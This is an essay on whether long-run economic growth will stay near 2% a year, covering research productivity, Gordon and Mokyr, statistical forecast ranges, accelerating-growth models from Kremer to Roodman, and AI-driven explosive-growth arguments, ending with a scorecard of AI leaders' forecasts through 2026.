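Extending a steady growth trend is safer if we know what has kept growth steady. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones breaks down the growth of output per hour in American private business, which averaged 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013. Changes in the workforce, mainly better education, contributed 0.3 percentage points, and more capital relative to output contributed 0.1. Total factor productivity, the part of growth left after accounting for labour and capital, contributed 2.0 points. Better technology is probably the largest part of that remainder.

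New technology comes mostly from research, and the amount of research has grown enormously. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using the identity

growth in technology = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) measures the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen about 41-fold.

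Companies kept Moore's law going by hiring more and more engineers, and the 2% growth trend may have depended on adding researchers in the same way. If each 1% improvement in technology makes the next 1% β% harder to find, and the number of researchers grows by n% a year, technology can improve steadily by only n ÷ β percent a year. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the whole economy. At that value, technology improves by about 1.3% a year when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, and by about 0.3% when it grows by 1%.

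*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) attributes about 80% of recent American growth to rising education and a rising share of people doing research, neither of which can rise forever. If only the remaining fifth lasted, growth would eventually fall from 2% a year to 0.4%. A century of growth at 0.4% would make people about 1.5 times as rich, compared with seven times at 2%.

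Jones doesn't predict that this will happen soon. Researchers are still a small share of the world's workers, so their number could grow for decades. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) lists falling population growth among the reasons for a slowdown. The factors he lists that could counter it are the large numbers of potential researchers in China and India, more women inventors, and AI that automates some of the work.

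The measurements can be disputed, partly because some research aims at benefits that GDP measures poorly, such as longer life. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity has mostly grown by constant amounts, not constant percentages. On that view, a falling percentage is normal and needs no special explanation involving ideas, but the outlook is no better. If income rose every year by 2% of today's level, without compounding, it would triple in a century.

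Steady growth therefore continues only if the number of people looking for ideas rises fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. That has happened for a long time, but it is not guaranteed to continue for another hundred years.

### Gordon's pessimism and Mokyr's reply

Robert Gordon is more pessimistic. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that a cluster of inventions between about 1870 and 1970 transformed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Running water, sewers and electricity reached nearly every home. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, and has not become faster since. Women no longer had to haul water or wash clothes by hand. He thinks computers and phones have changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment and communication.

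Gordon adds that America faces an ageing population, stalled progress in education, rising inequality and government debt. He predicted that from 2015 to 2040 output per person would grow by only 0.8% a year, and the median person's after-tax income by 0.3% a year. At 0.8% a year, output per person would take 87 years to double.

So far Gordon has been too pessimistic. American output per person grew by about 1.7% a year between 2015 and 2024, despite a pandemic. His forecast covers 25 years, so it could still prove right, but growth would now have to average about 0.3% a year until 2040. In 2020 he also bet Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who is more hopeful about digital technology, $400 that American productivity growth would average no more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s.

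Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks Gordon overlooks how technology helps science. Better lenses made it possible to see bacteria, and later instruments let biologists read DNA. Those discoveries led to new technology, including better instruments. Mokyr accepts that the easiest inventions have already been made but says scientific progress keeps making harder ones possible. He also thinks GDP misses much of the benefit, as Nordhaus found with light.

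Gordon and Mokyr partly answer different questions. Mokyr gives good reasons to expect remarkable inventions, but he offers no growth rate, and growth can be slow despite such inventions if they affect only a small part of the economy. Gordon is right that indoor plumbing can only be introduced once. But he has to judge future inventions by the ones he can already see, which is a weakness because nobody in 1870 could have listed the inventions he now considers unrepeatable.

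### Putting a range on the next century

Climate economists have had to handle this uncertainty more carefully than most, because richer people tend to burn more fuel and can afford more protection from climate damage. The US government's estimates of that damage long relied on five scenarios of future growth and emissions. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* describes critics' objection that these scenarios didn't cover the real uncertainty. In response, researchers began to estimate probabilities.

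Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus estimated in two ways how fast income per person would grow up to 2100. They surveyed a panel of economists, and they separately used a statistical method designed to pick out long-run trends and their variability. The University of Illinois summarised the results in *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018). The central estimate for the world was 2.03% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Nordhaus said that "prospects are good, but uncertainties are much greater than people realize".

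Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, relied on data alone, with figures for 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. They first smoothed out booms and slumps, keeping only movements that last about fifteen years or longer. They then split the logarithm of each country's income into two parts:

income of a country = common trend + that country's own position.

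The common trend roughly follows the average of the rich countries, and its growth rate can drift over time. A country's own position moves back towards a long-run average very slowly. For a typical country, the link with its starting position takes more than two centuries to weaken by half.

Forecasting the countries together prevents some absurd results. When Müller and colleagues used only South Korea's history, their middle forecast was that Koreans would be more than six times as rich as Americans in a hundred years. In the joint model, Korea's growth slows as its income approaches that of the other rich countries.

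The table converts both studies' growth rates into income after a hundred years, as a multiple of today's. Each range has about a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome. For Christensen and colleagues, the range is one standard deviation either side of the central estimate.

| Forecast of income per person | Central growth rate | Two-thirds range | Central multiple after 100 years | Range of multiples |
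|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues, world | 2.03% | 0.93% to 3.13% | 7.5 | 2.5 to 22 |
| Müller and colleagues, world | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.0% | 7.2 | 3.0 to 19 |
| Müller and colleagues, common trend | 1.9% | 0.9% to 2.7% | 6.6 | 2.4 to 14 |

For the United States, Müller and colleagues give a range of 0.7% to 2.6%, which would make Americans 2 to 13 times as rich. The central estimates agree with the simple 2% rule, but the ranges are much wider than Keynes's four to eight times, and there is still a one-in-three chance that actual growth falls outside them.

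Müller and colleagues tested their method by withholding later data and forecasting it. With data up to 1977, the model was too optimistic, and about half of the countries landed in the bottom quarter of their predicted ranges. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better. The common trend grew more slowly than the middle forecast in all six tests, but the tests overlap so much that this is weak evidence of a bias. The published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), still describes the uncertainty over a hundred years as very wide.

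NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a more recent comparison of American forecasting models, gives somewhat lower figures. Its middle projection for GDP growth is 1.5% a year, with a 68% range of 0.7% to 2.3%. For labour productivity growth, the range is 1% to 2%.

### Whether the ranges allow for AI

These ranges are wide enough to include the effects of AI as a strong successor to electricity or the computer. If AI raised growth from 2% to 2.5% a year for the whole century, incomes would rise nearly 12-fold instead of 7-fold, well inside both studies' ranges for the world. A one-time gain of 19%, as in Jones's calculation, would be very small compared with the width of these ranges.

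If output per person grew explosively, by 30% a year, for just ten years and by 2% a year for the other ninety, incomes would rise about 82-fold, an average of 4.5% a year over the century. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) surveyed ten economists, including Gordon, Brynjolfsson, Jones and Pritchett, about growth up to 2300. Their combined answers put only a 1% chance on average growth above 4.4% a year. Nine of the economists first answered eleven questions with known answers, and six of the nine had acceptable calibration, a high share for such panels.

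However, neither survey shows that economists had considered explosive growth from AI and rejected it. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) examines the survey by Christensen and colleagues, in which every expert was at least 90% sure that growth would average below 5% a year. But the organisers had shown the experts growth rates only for 1900–2000, told them nothing about how AI might speed growth up, and didn't ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Davidson notes that their answers are strictly compatible with a 9% chance of explosive growth, though he doubts that they had such a possibility in mind.

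The statistical projections exclude an unprecedented burst of growth more directly. When Rennert and colleagues adapted the model of Müller and colleagues, they cut off paths that went beyond both the experts' extreme range and the fastest growth any country had sustained over the same number of years. Over fifty years, that record was 7% a year, in Equatorial Guinea, which had found oil. No country in their historical data had averaged more than 3% for a century. This was a sensible way to remove freak results from a climate model, but it rules out such a burst by assumption.

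The original model has no such limit, but its range still depends on a judgement about how far the long-run growth rate can drift. Müller and colleagues found that their 118 years of data could barely improve on their starting assumption about this. Assuming half as much drift narrowed the two-thirds range for world income after a century to between 4 and 17 times today's level, while assuming 50% more widened it to between 2 and 21 times. Someone who thinks AI could change the growth rate far more than anything since 1900 did would start with a different assumption, and the data since 1900 could do little to correct it.

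## The argument that growth speeds up over the long run

Economic data since 1900 show little about how much the long-run growth rate might change, because it hardly changed in the leading country. Longer records show a much larger change. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, uses a series in which total world output rose about 460-fold between 10,000 BC and 1820, then another 100-fold by 2019. Growth, including both population growth and higher incomes, averaged 0.05% a year in the first period and 2.3% in the second.

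From 1000 to 1700, world population grew by about 0.12% a year and living standards hardly rose. A forecaster in 1700 who expected that pattern to continue would have predicted that world output would grow by less than 50% by 2019. It actually grew about 200-fold. Some people therefore regard acceleration as the normal long-run pattern and the 2% trend as a short period of steady growth within it.

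### More people, more ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave the best-known explanation of the acceleration. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, so a larger population should improve technology faster because it has more potential inventors. Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that better technology increases the population rather than income per person.

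Let p be the population and A the level of technology. On a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where α is below 1 because each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A ÷ p^(1 − α). If population always grows until income falls back to subsistence, a 1% improvement in technology supports 1 ÷ (1 − α) percent more people, or 3% more if α is two-thirds. Kremer assumes that technology grows at the rate g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Together, these assumptions give

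growth rate of population = g ÷ (1 − α) × p.

Under ordinary compound growth, the rate stays the same as the population gets larger. Here it doubles whenever the population doubles. If we write k for g ÷ (1 − α) and p₀ for the starting population, the population after t years is

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1/p₀ − k × t).

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero when t = 1 ÷ (k × p₀), which makes the predicted population infinite. This happens on a definite date because each doubling takes half as long as the last. Kremer estimated that annual growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every billion people. Starting from one billion, the first doubling takes about 95 years, the next 48 and the next 24, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 191 years. Starting from the three billion people alive in 1960, the predicted population becomes infinite in 2023.

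In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made a similar calculation in *Doomsday* from two thousand years of data. They calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date presumably chosen as a joke. The actual world population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

The table shows average growth rates calculated from Kremer's population figures.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth a year | Time to double at that rate |
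|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% | 15,500 years |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 million | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 570 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 1,560 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500–1800 | 425 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.6% | 117 years |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% | 67 years |
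| 1960–1990 | 3.0 billion | 1.9% | 37 years |

Kremer also compared places that could not share ideas. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger landmasses should have been ahead by 1500, and they were. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the five places had a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order if size made no difference.

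Five places are a small sample, though, and they differed in other ways that mattered, such as which crops and animals people could domesticate. The model also predicts the ranking of the five places better than it predicts the numbers. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the population density estimated for the Americas.

### Smaller families broke the loop

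Kremer's curve stopped fitting the data because of the same change that made Malthus's prediction fail. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown. Families can only grow so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise. Richer parents have more surviving children at low incomes but fewer at higher incomes, partly because time spent raising children costs more in lost wages. Population growth therefore rises with income and then falls, so the population curve no longer heads toward infinity. Kremer already knew about the slowdown when he wrote, so the model is a reasonable explanation of it rather than a successful prediction.

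In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. Now that families are smaller, extra output still pays for research but no longer leads to more people who could do it.

Growth in total output has slowed as well. According to a comment on the online post *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 but by only about 3.5% a year three doublings later. On an accelerating curve, growth should have been considerably faster by then.

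### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, interprets the long record as a few periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In a paper from 2000 he fitted world output with three growth "modes": hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled roughly every 224,000 years in the first and every 900 years in the second. Since the Second World War it has doubled about every 15 years, according to Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?*

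Farming therefore made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's figures for total output come mainly from De Long (1998), whose early estimates depend on Kremer's population numbers.

Hanson's version fits the slowdown since the 1960s better, because growth within a mode doesn't have to accelerate. But it gives very little indication of when the next jump will come. There have been two jumps in about 12,000 years, which suggests a chance of about 2% in any given century. If we count doublings of output instead of years, there have been two jumps in roughly 15 doublings. At 3% growth the next century will contain more than four doublings, which puts the chance of a jump at about 40%. Two jumps are too few to show whether we should count in years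 or doublings.

### Roodman's forecast of infinity in 2047

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model that allowed for accidents of history such as plagues and wars. In it, growth tends to be faster when output is larger, and random shocks push output up or down. He fitted the model to his series for world output and simulated 10,000 futures from 2019. In half of the simulations, output had become infinite by 2047, with a 95% range around that date of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that growth would never explode was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

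Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, though he doesn't expect infinite output. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that growth depletes, output exploded and then crashed.

He also tested how surprising each historical figure was, given only the earlier ones. Actual output in 1820 was higher than about 95% of the simulations based on data up to 1700, and the results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. So even a forecaster in 1700 who knew that growth tends to accelerate would probably have underestimated the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, however, output has been low relative to the simulations four times in a row.

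A simple version of the model shows how large the recent error is. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B. If B is 0, growth is steady, and if B is 1, it follows Kremer's curve. For any B above 0, output becomes infinite after

1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

years. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman puts B at about 0.55. For output to become infinite in 2047, growth would have had to be about 6.5% a year in 2019 and about 9% in 2026. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year, and has grown by about 3% a year since. The curve fits twelve thousand years of history well but has been far off for the past few decades.

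### What the ancient figures can show

Garfinkel (2020) objects in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the early data are too poor to support such curves. Most of the data come from one book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer used that book, De Long used Kremer, and Hanson relied on De Long, so the similar patterns they found do not independently confirm each other.

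Kremer partly answers this objection by arguing that random errors would work against his finding. If the population estimate for one date is too low by chance, growth after that date will look too fast, so small populations will appear to grow quickly, whereas he found that they grew slowly. He adds that McEvedy and Jones expected population to jump after a major invention and then level off, so they are unlikely to have biased the figures in his favour. Nobody doubts that ancient growth was tiny by modern standards.

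The middle of the record supports Kremer's argument less well. In his own figures, population grew about a third as fast in the first millennium AD as in the previous millennium, although it started more than three times as large as the previous one had. Yakovenko (2025), in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that early population growth was close to exponential, at about 0.05% a year, then gradually sped up. Population followed a curve like Kremer's only from about 1700, a change Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

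This supports Garfinkel's other objection, that industrialisation may have been a one-off transition and not the latest stage of a continuous acceleration. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above 0 implies that output becomes infinite in a finite time. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If an economy grew by 0.05% a year for ten thousand years, discovered coal and steam, and then grew by 2.3% a year ever after, a curve fitted to the whole record would show growth rising with output. It would therefore predict infinite output in a finite time, even though the economy's growth rate would stay at 2.3%.

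In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the whole record, though the fit depends heavily on the last three centuries.

### AI workers in place of children

Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report on explosive growth that AI could restore the link between higher output and more workers, which broke when people began having smaller families. If AI systems and robots can do human work, extra output can pay for more of them, just as it once supported more people. Some of these machines would do research, which would raise output further. They could also multiply much faster than people, who take about twenty years to grow up.

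An ordinary economy can't grow quickly just by building machines, because each one adds less when the number of workers stays the same. If machines can do every task, that limit disappears, and

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

If the economy invests 20% of its output, produces 0.4 units of output a year from each unit of capital and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it grows by 3% a year. If machines become twice as productive, growth rises to 11%. If they become about 4.4 times as productive as today, it reaches 30%. In today's economy, by contrast, machines that were twice as productive would make people richer but wouldn't keep raising growth, because the number of workers to use them would still be limited.

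Population growth limits the number of human researchers, but the number of AI researchers can grow along with output, which grows faster as technology improves. So ideas getting harder to find delays the acceleration in growth but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain.

The fit between Kremer's curve and the distant past matters much less to this argument than the assumption that machines can replace labour.

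### Growth can't last for ever

Steady growth is also hard to sustain indefinitely. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that 2% growth for another 8,200 years would multiply the world economy by 3 × 10⁷⁰. That is probably more than the number of atoms in our galaxy, so each atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he responds to readers who thought creativity could keep improving life without using more material. He accepts that growth needn't always use more matter, but doubts that it could continue this way for thousands of years.

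Since 2% growth must end at some point, Karnofsky sees it as a passing phase that could give way to stagnation, explosion or collapse. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 2% growth is permanent, but it doesn't help much with forecasts for the next century, when 2% growth would multiply output only sevenfold. Growth could also slow so gradually that nobody alive today would notice.

Physical limits would affect explosive growth much sooner. At 30% a year, output would reach Karnofsky's multiple in about 620 years, but energy could run short long before then. People use about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth receives nearly 9,000 times that from the Sun. If energy use also grew by 30% a year, it would equal all that sunlight after about 35 years. Better efficiency or power from space could delay this, while shortages of land, metals or permits could stop growth much earlier. But twenty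 years of such growth would make the economy about 190 times as large, so physical limits are a better argument against a long period of explosive growth than against any explosive growth.

### The tasks that machines can't do

Weak links are a more immediate obstacle. Kremer helped to develop the idea in another 1993 paper, on his "O-ring" theory of economic development. The theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes production in which one badly done task can spoil the rest. As Conversable Economist points out, AI will not create more land or natural resources, and organisations and politics can also be slow to change.

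Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build an economy out of many necessary tasks. Their model depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks gives only a finite amount of output. When machines perform tasks that account for a share s of GDP infinitely well, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

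(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

If AI takes over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third of GDP, then GDP rises by about 19% with their preferred σ of 0.3. With a σ of 0.5 it rises by 50%, with 0.75 it more than triples, and with 1 it becomes infinite. The right value is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti mention Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that is for substitution between capital and labour, which isn't quite the same thing.

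In the historical half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the main tasks in several industries and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. Their lower estimate, with σ at 0.1, is 57%. The 2% trend therefore already includes a great deal of automation, and more automation at the old pace need not raise it much.

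### When the model explodes

Jones and Tonetti model a future in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. They compare two rates of progress. In one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in private business as a whole since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. They also vary how much work machines can eventually do.

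| Work left for people in the end | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Growth explodes, but after 2100 | Incomes become infinite before 2060 |
| A share that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 and keeps rising slowly | Growth also explodes by about 2060 |
| 3% of tasks | Much the same until about 2100, then growth falls towards 0.5% | Fast growth at first, then a fall towards 0.5% |

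In the left-hand column, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three cases are almost identical for 75 years, so we could not tell from growth statistics over that period whether an explosion or a slowdown was coming.

The right-hand column starts with growth of 4.2% in about 2020. In newer simulations from slides by Jones, growth starts at 4.7%, and people in 2040 are 3.2 times as rich as they would be on the old trend. American income per person has grown by only about 2% a year since 2020, so growth has already fallen short of this scenario. The scenario describes what would happen if all machines began to improve as computers have, which hasn't happened yet.

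Future output depends heavily on whether a few tasks always require people. If machines do 95% of tasks infinitely well and people must do the other 5%, output rises only 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. After that, it grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti set this rate at 0.5% a year, largely by judgement. Their examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

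Bayesian Investor replies that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer among the weak links. He expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and thinks growth won't need any tasks they still can't do, perhaps including professional sport. He still expects other limits, such as energy, to remain. He is partly right, because a machine that can do the slowest task removes the labour shortage there. But whether a task matters to growth depends on what people buy. If goods become almost free and people spend most of their money on human care, measured growth will depend increasingly on care.

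The pace of automation matters too. For the middle row of the table, where human work shrinks but never disappears, Jones and Tonetti give a rough test:

Φ = (yearly improvement of people + yearly automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth rate.

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If people improve by 0.5% a year, σ is 0.3 and growth starts at 3%, Φ exceeds 1 only if the automation rate is at least about 1.75% a year. The historical rate is 1.7% in private business and about 4% in the computer industry.

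The historical figure is so close to the threshold that this part of the result depends on how accurately ChatGPT assessed old factory and office work. If the true rate were half as high, the same formula would give a Φ of about 0.57. Growth would then settle at about 1.3% a year if population grew by 1% a year, and would gradually fall to zero if population stopped growing. Even a Φ just above 1 would not bring explosive growth soon.

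The timing also depends on how fast machines improve after they replace human labour. Under the earlier assumptions about investment, a fully automated economy needs machines about 4.4 times as productive as today's to grow by 30% a year. Machines would take about 36 years to improve that much at the private-business rate, or about 15 years at the computer industry's rate. Explosive growth by 2040 would therefore require machines to replace nearly all labour very soon and then improve at least as fast as computers have.

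Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, similarly found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress.

### How much of the case depends on history

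Davidson's argument would be only slightly weaker if every population estimate before 1700 were badly wrong, because it depends only on machines that can do nearly all work, investment in more of them and continuing improvements in technology. And growth would end up slow if people always had to do 5% of essential tasks, even if the ancient population figures were perfect and matched Kremer's curve exactly.

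History shows that growth rates can change dramatically, so 150 years of steady American growth does not justify dismissing the claim that growth could speed up. It also shows that growth can accelerate when extra output supports more people who have ideas. I would not conclude much more from it, because the record contains only two jumps, the data are poor, and the curve has not fit actual growth since the 1960s.

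 Most of the weight falls on the claim that AI can replace labour.

That claim has to cover research as well as production. As Jones points out, computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. If AI could make those decisions too, the number of researchers would no longer depend on the birth rate. Replacing researchers would still not be enough for explosive growth if the rest of the economy needed people. An AI that could do all the work of scientists but none of the work of electricians might produce many inventions, but the number of electricians would limit how quickly anyone could install them.

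## Forecasts of AI abundance and the evidence so far, 2021 to 2026

In "Moore's Law for Everything" (March 2021), Sam Altman predicted that AI would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, work on assembly lines within ten, and in later decades do almost everything, including scientific research. He expected prices to fall sharply as AI replaced labour, which makes up much of the cost of most goods. He asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades.

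Altman's five-year prediction came true, but his forecast that prices would halve every two years has not. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between early 2021 and 2026, while halving every two years would have cut them by more than 80%. Altman didn't say when the halving would start, so the forecast can't be called wrong yet.

The essay's one precise figure for incomes relies on much more ordinary assumptions. Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land, with the proceeds shared equally among adults. He valued the companies at $50 trillion and the land at $30 trillion, assumed both would double in ten years, and took off 15% because the tax would lower their value. That gives

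0.025 × 2 × $80 trillion × 0.85 ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600

a year, which he put at about $13,500. By his own account company values had doubled about once a decade for a century, so the sum requires no help from AI. It does require Congress to pass the tax, which it hasn't done.

Altman also wrote that the next hundred years would bring far more progress than all the time since people first controlled fire. If income is a fair measure of progress, steady growth of 2% a year is enough to make this true. At that rate, income grows about sevenfold in a century, which is a larger increase than in all of earlier history. By that measure, the same prediction would also have been correct in 1926.

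Altman's 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", has the same problem. He reassures readers that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" and that we are on one smooth curve. But an exponential curve looks the same from every point only because its growth rate is constant. The image therefore supports the claim about the level of prosperity but fits poorly with the claim about its speed.

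### Andreessen, Amodei and Musk

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists problems that technology has solved, such as darkness with electric light and starvation with the Green Revolution, and ends with poverty, which he expects technology to solve by creating abundance. Poverty is the only problem on the list still to be solved, and the rest are successes he picked in hindsight. He also reuses Strauss's phrase, predicting that if intelligence and energy both become "too cheap to meter", all physical goods will become as cheap as pencils. He gives no date, so his forecast is as hard to refute as Condorcet's.

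Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was more specific in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). He thought "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He predicted that biology and medicine would then make fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten years. He also discussed what would hold AI back, including slow experiments, missing data and human institutions. He was less confident about growth and inequality than about inventions.

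For poor countries, Amodei described a "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth that would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in five to ten years. Adjusted for price differences, China's income per person is about five times the region's, and a fivefold rise at 20% a year takes nearly nine years, which is toward the slow end of his range. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several such claims, including Amodei's later statement that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas interpret "economic doublings" as growth of 100% a year.

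Musk's forecasts are the most extreme. In December 2025 he wrote that double-digit economic growth was 12 to 18 months away and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. The next month he said on a podcast that people needn't save for retirement ten or twenty years ahead because it wouldn't matter.

Catch-up growth is a better historical argument in these essays than the lamplighter comparison. Japan, South Korea and China grew quickly because they had a backlog of foreign technology to install. If AI invented things faster than companies could adopt them, the richest countries would have a backlog of their own, which would remove one of the main reasons why they grow slowly. But even the fastest large countries grew only about 10% a year during their catch-up, and they were copying methods that already worked elsewhere. The precedent supports growth of several percent a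 year much better than it supports 15%, and it doesn't support 30% or 100% at all.

### The claims that have dates

| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Software reads legal documents and gives medical advice | 2026 | True |
| Altman, 2021 | It does assembly-line work | 2031 | Open |
| Musk, 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
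| Altman, 2025 | AI agents "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | 2025 | Missed or late |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Autumn 2025 | Missed or late |
| Altman, 2025 | AI systems find novel insights | 2026 | True |
| Musk, 2025 | Double-digit growth | Mid-2027 at the latest | No sign of it |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Growth of 30% a year or more | About 2034 | Open |

The three misses come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard with only 5 of its 11 forecasts settled by September 2026. It lists one success, an AI system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The fourth miss was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. These 11 forecasts are a poor sample for the same reasons as any other collection of famous forecasts.

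Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasters over 18 months and reached a nearly opposite verdict. He found that company leaders were a little too optimistic and almost everyone else expected too little progress. A reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have predicted progress well. The disagreement is mostly about how to grade a forecast that comes true late.

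Todd, who writes about AI and careers, counted his own forecasts among those that were too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September of that year. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. In September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof, and by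 October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

He attributes his errors partly to misreading test scores, which tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A rise from 2% to 4% therefore represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, and someone who extends the early scores in a straight line will greatly underestimate later ones.

Forecasters in another survey did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For a test of hacking, the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore too strong, but the clear errors were underestimates, as he describes.

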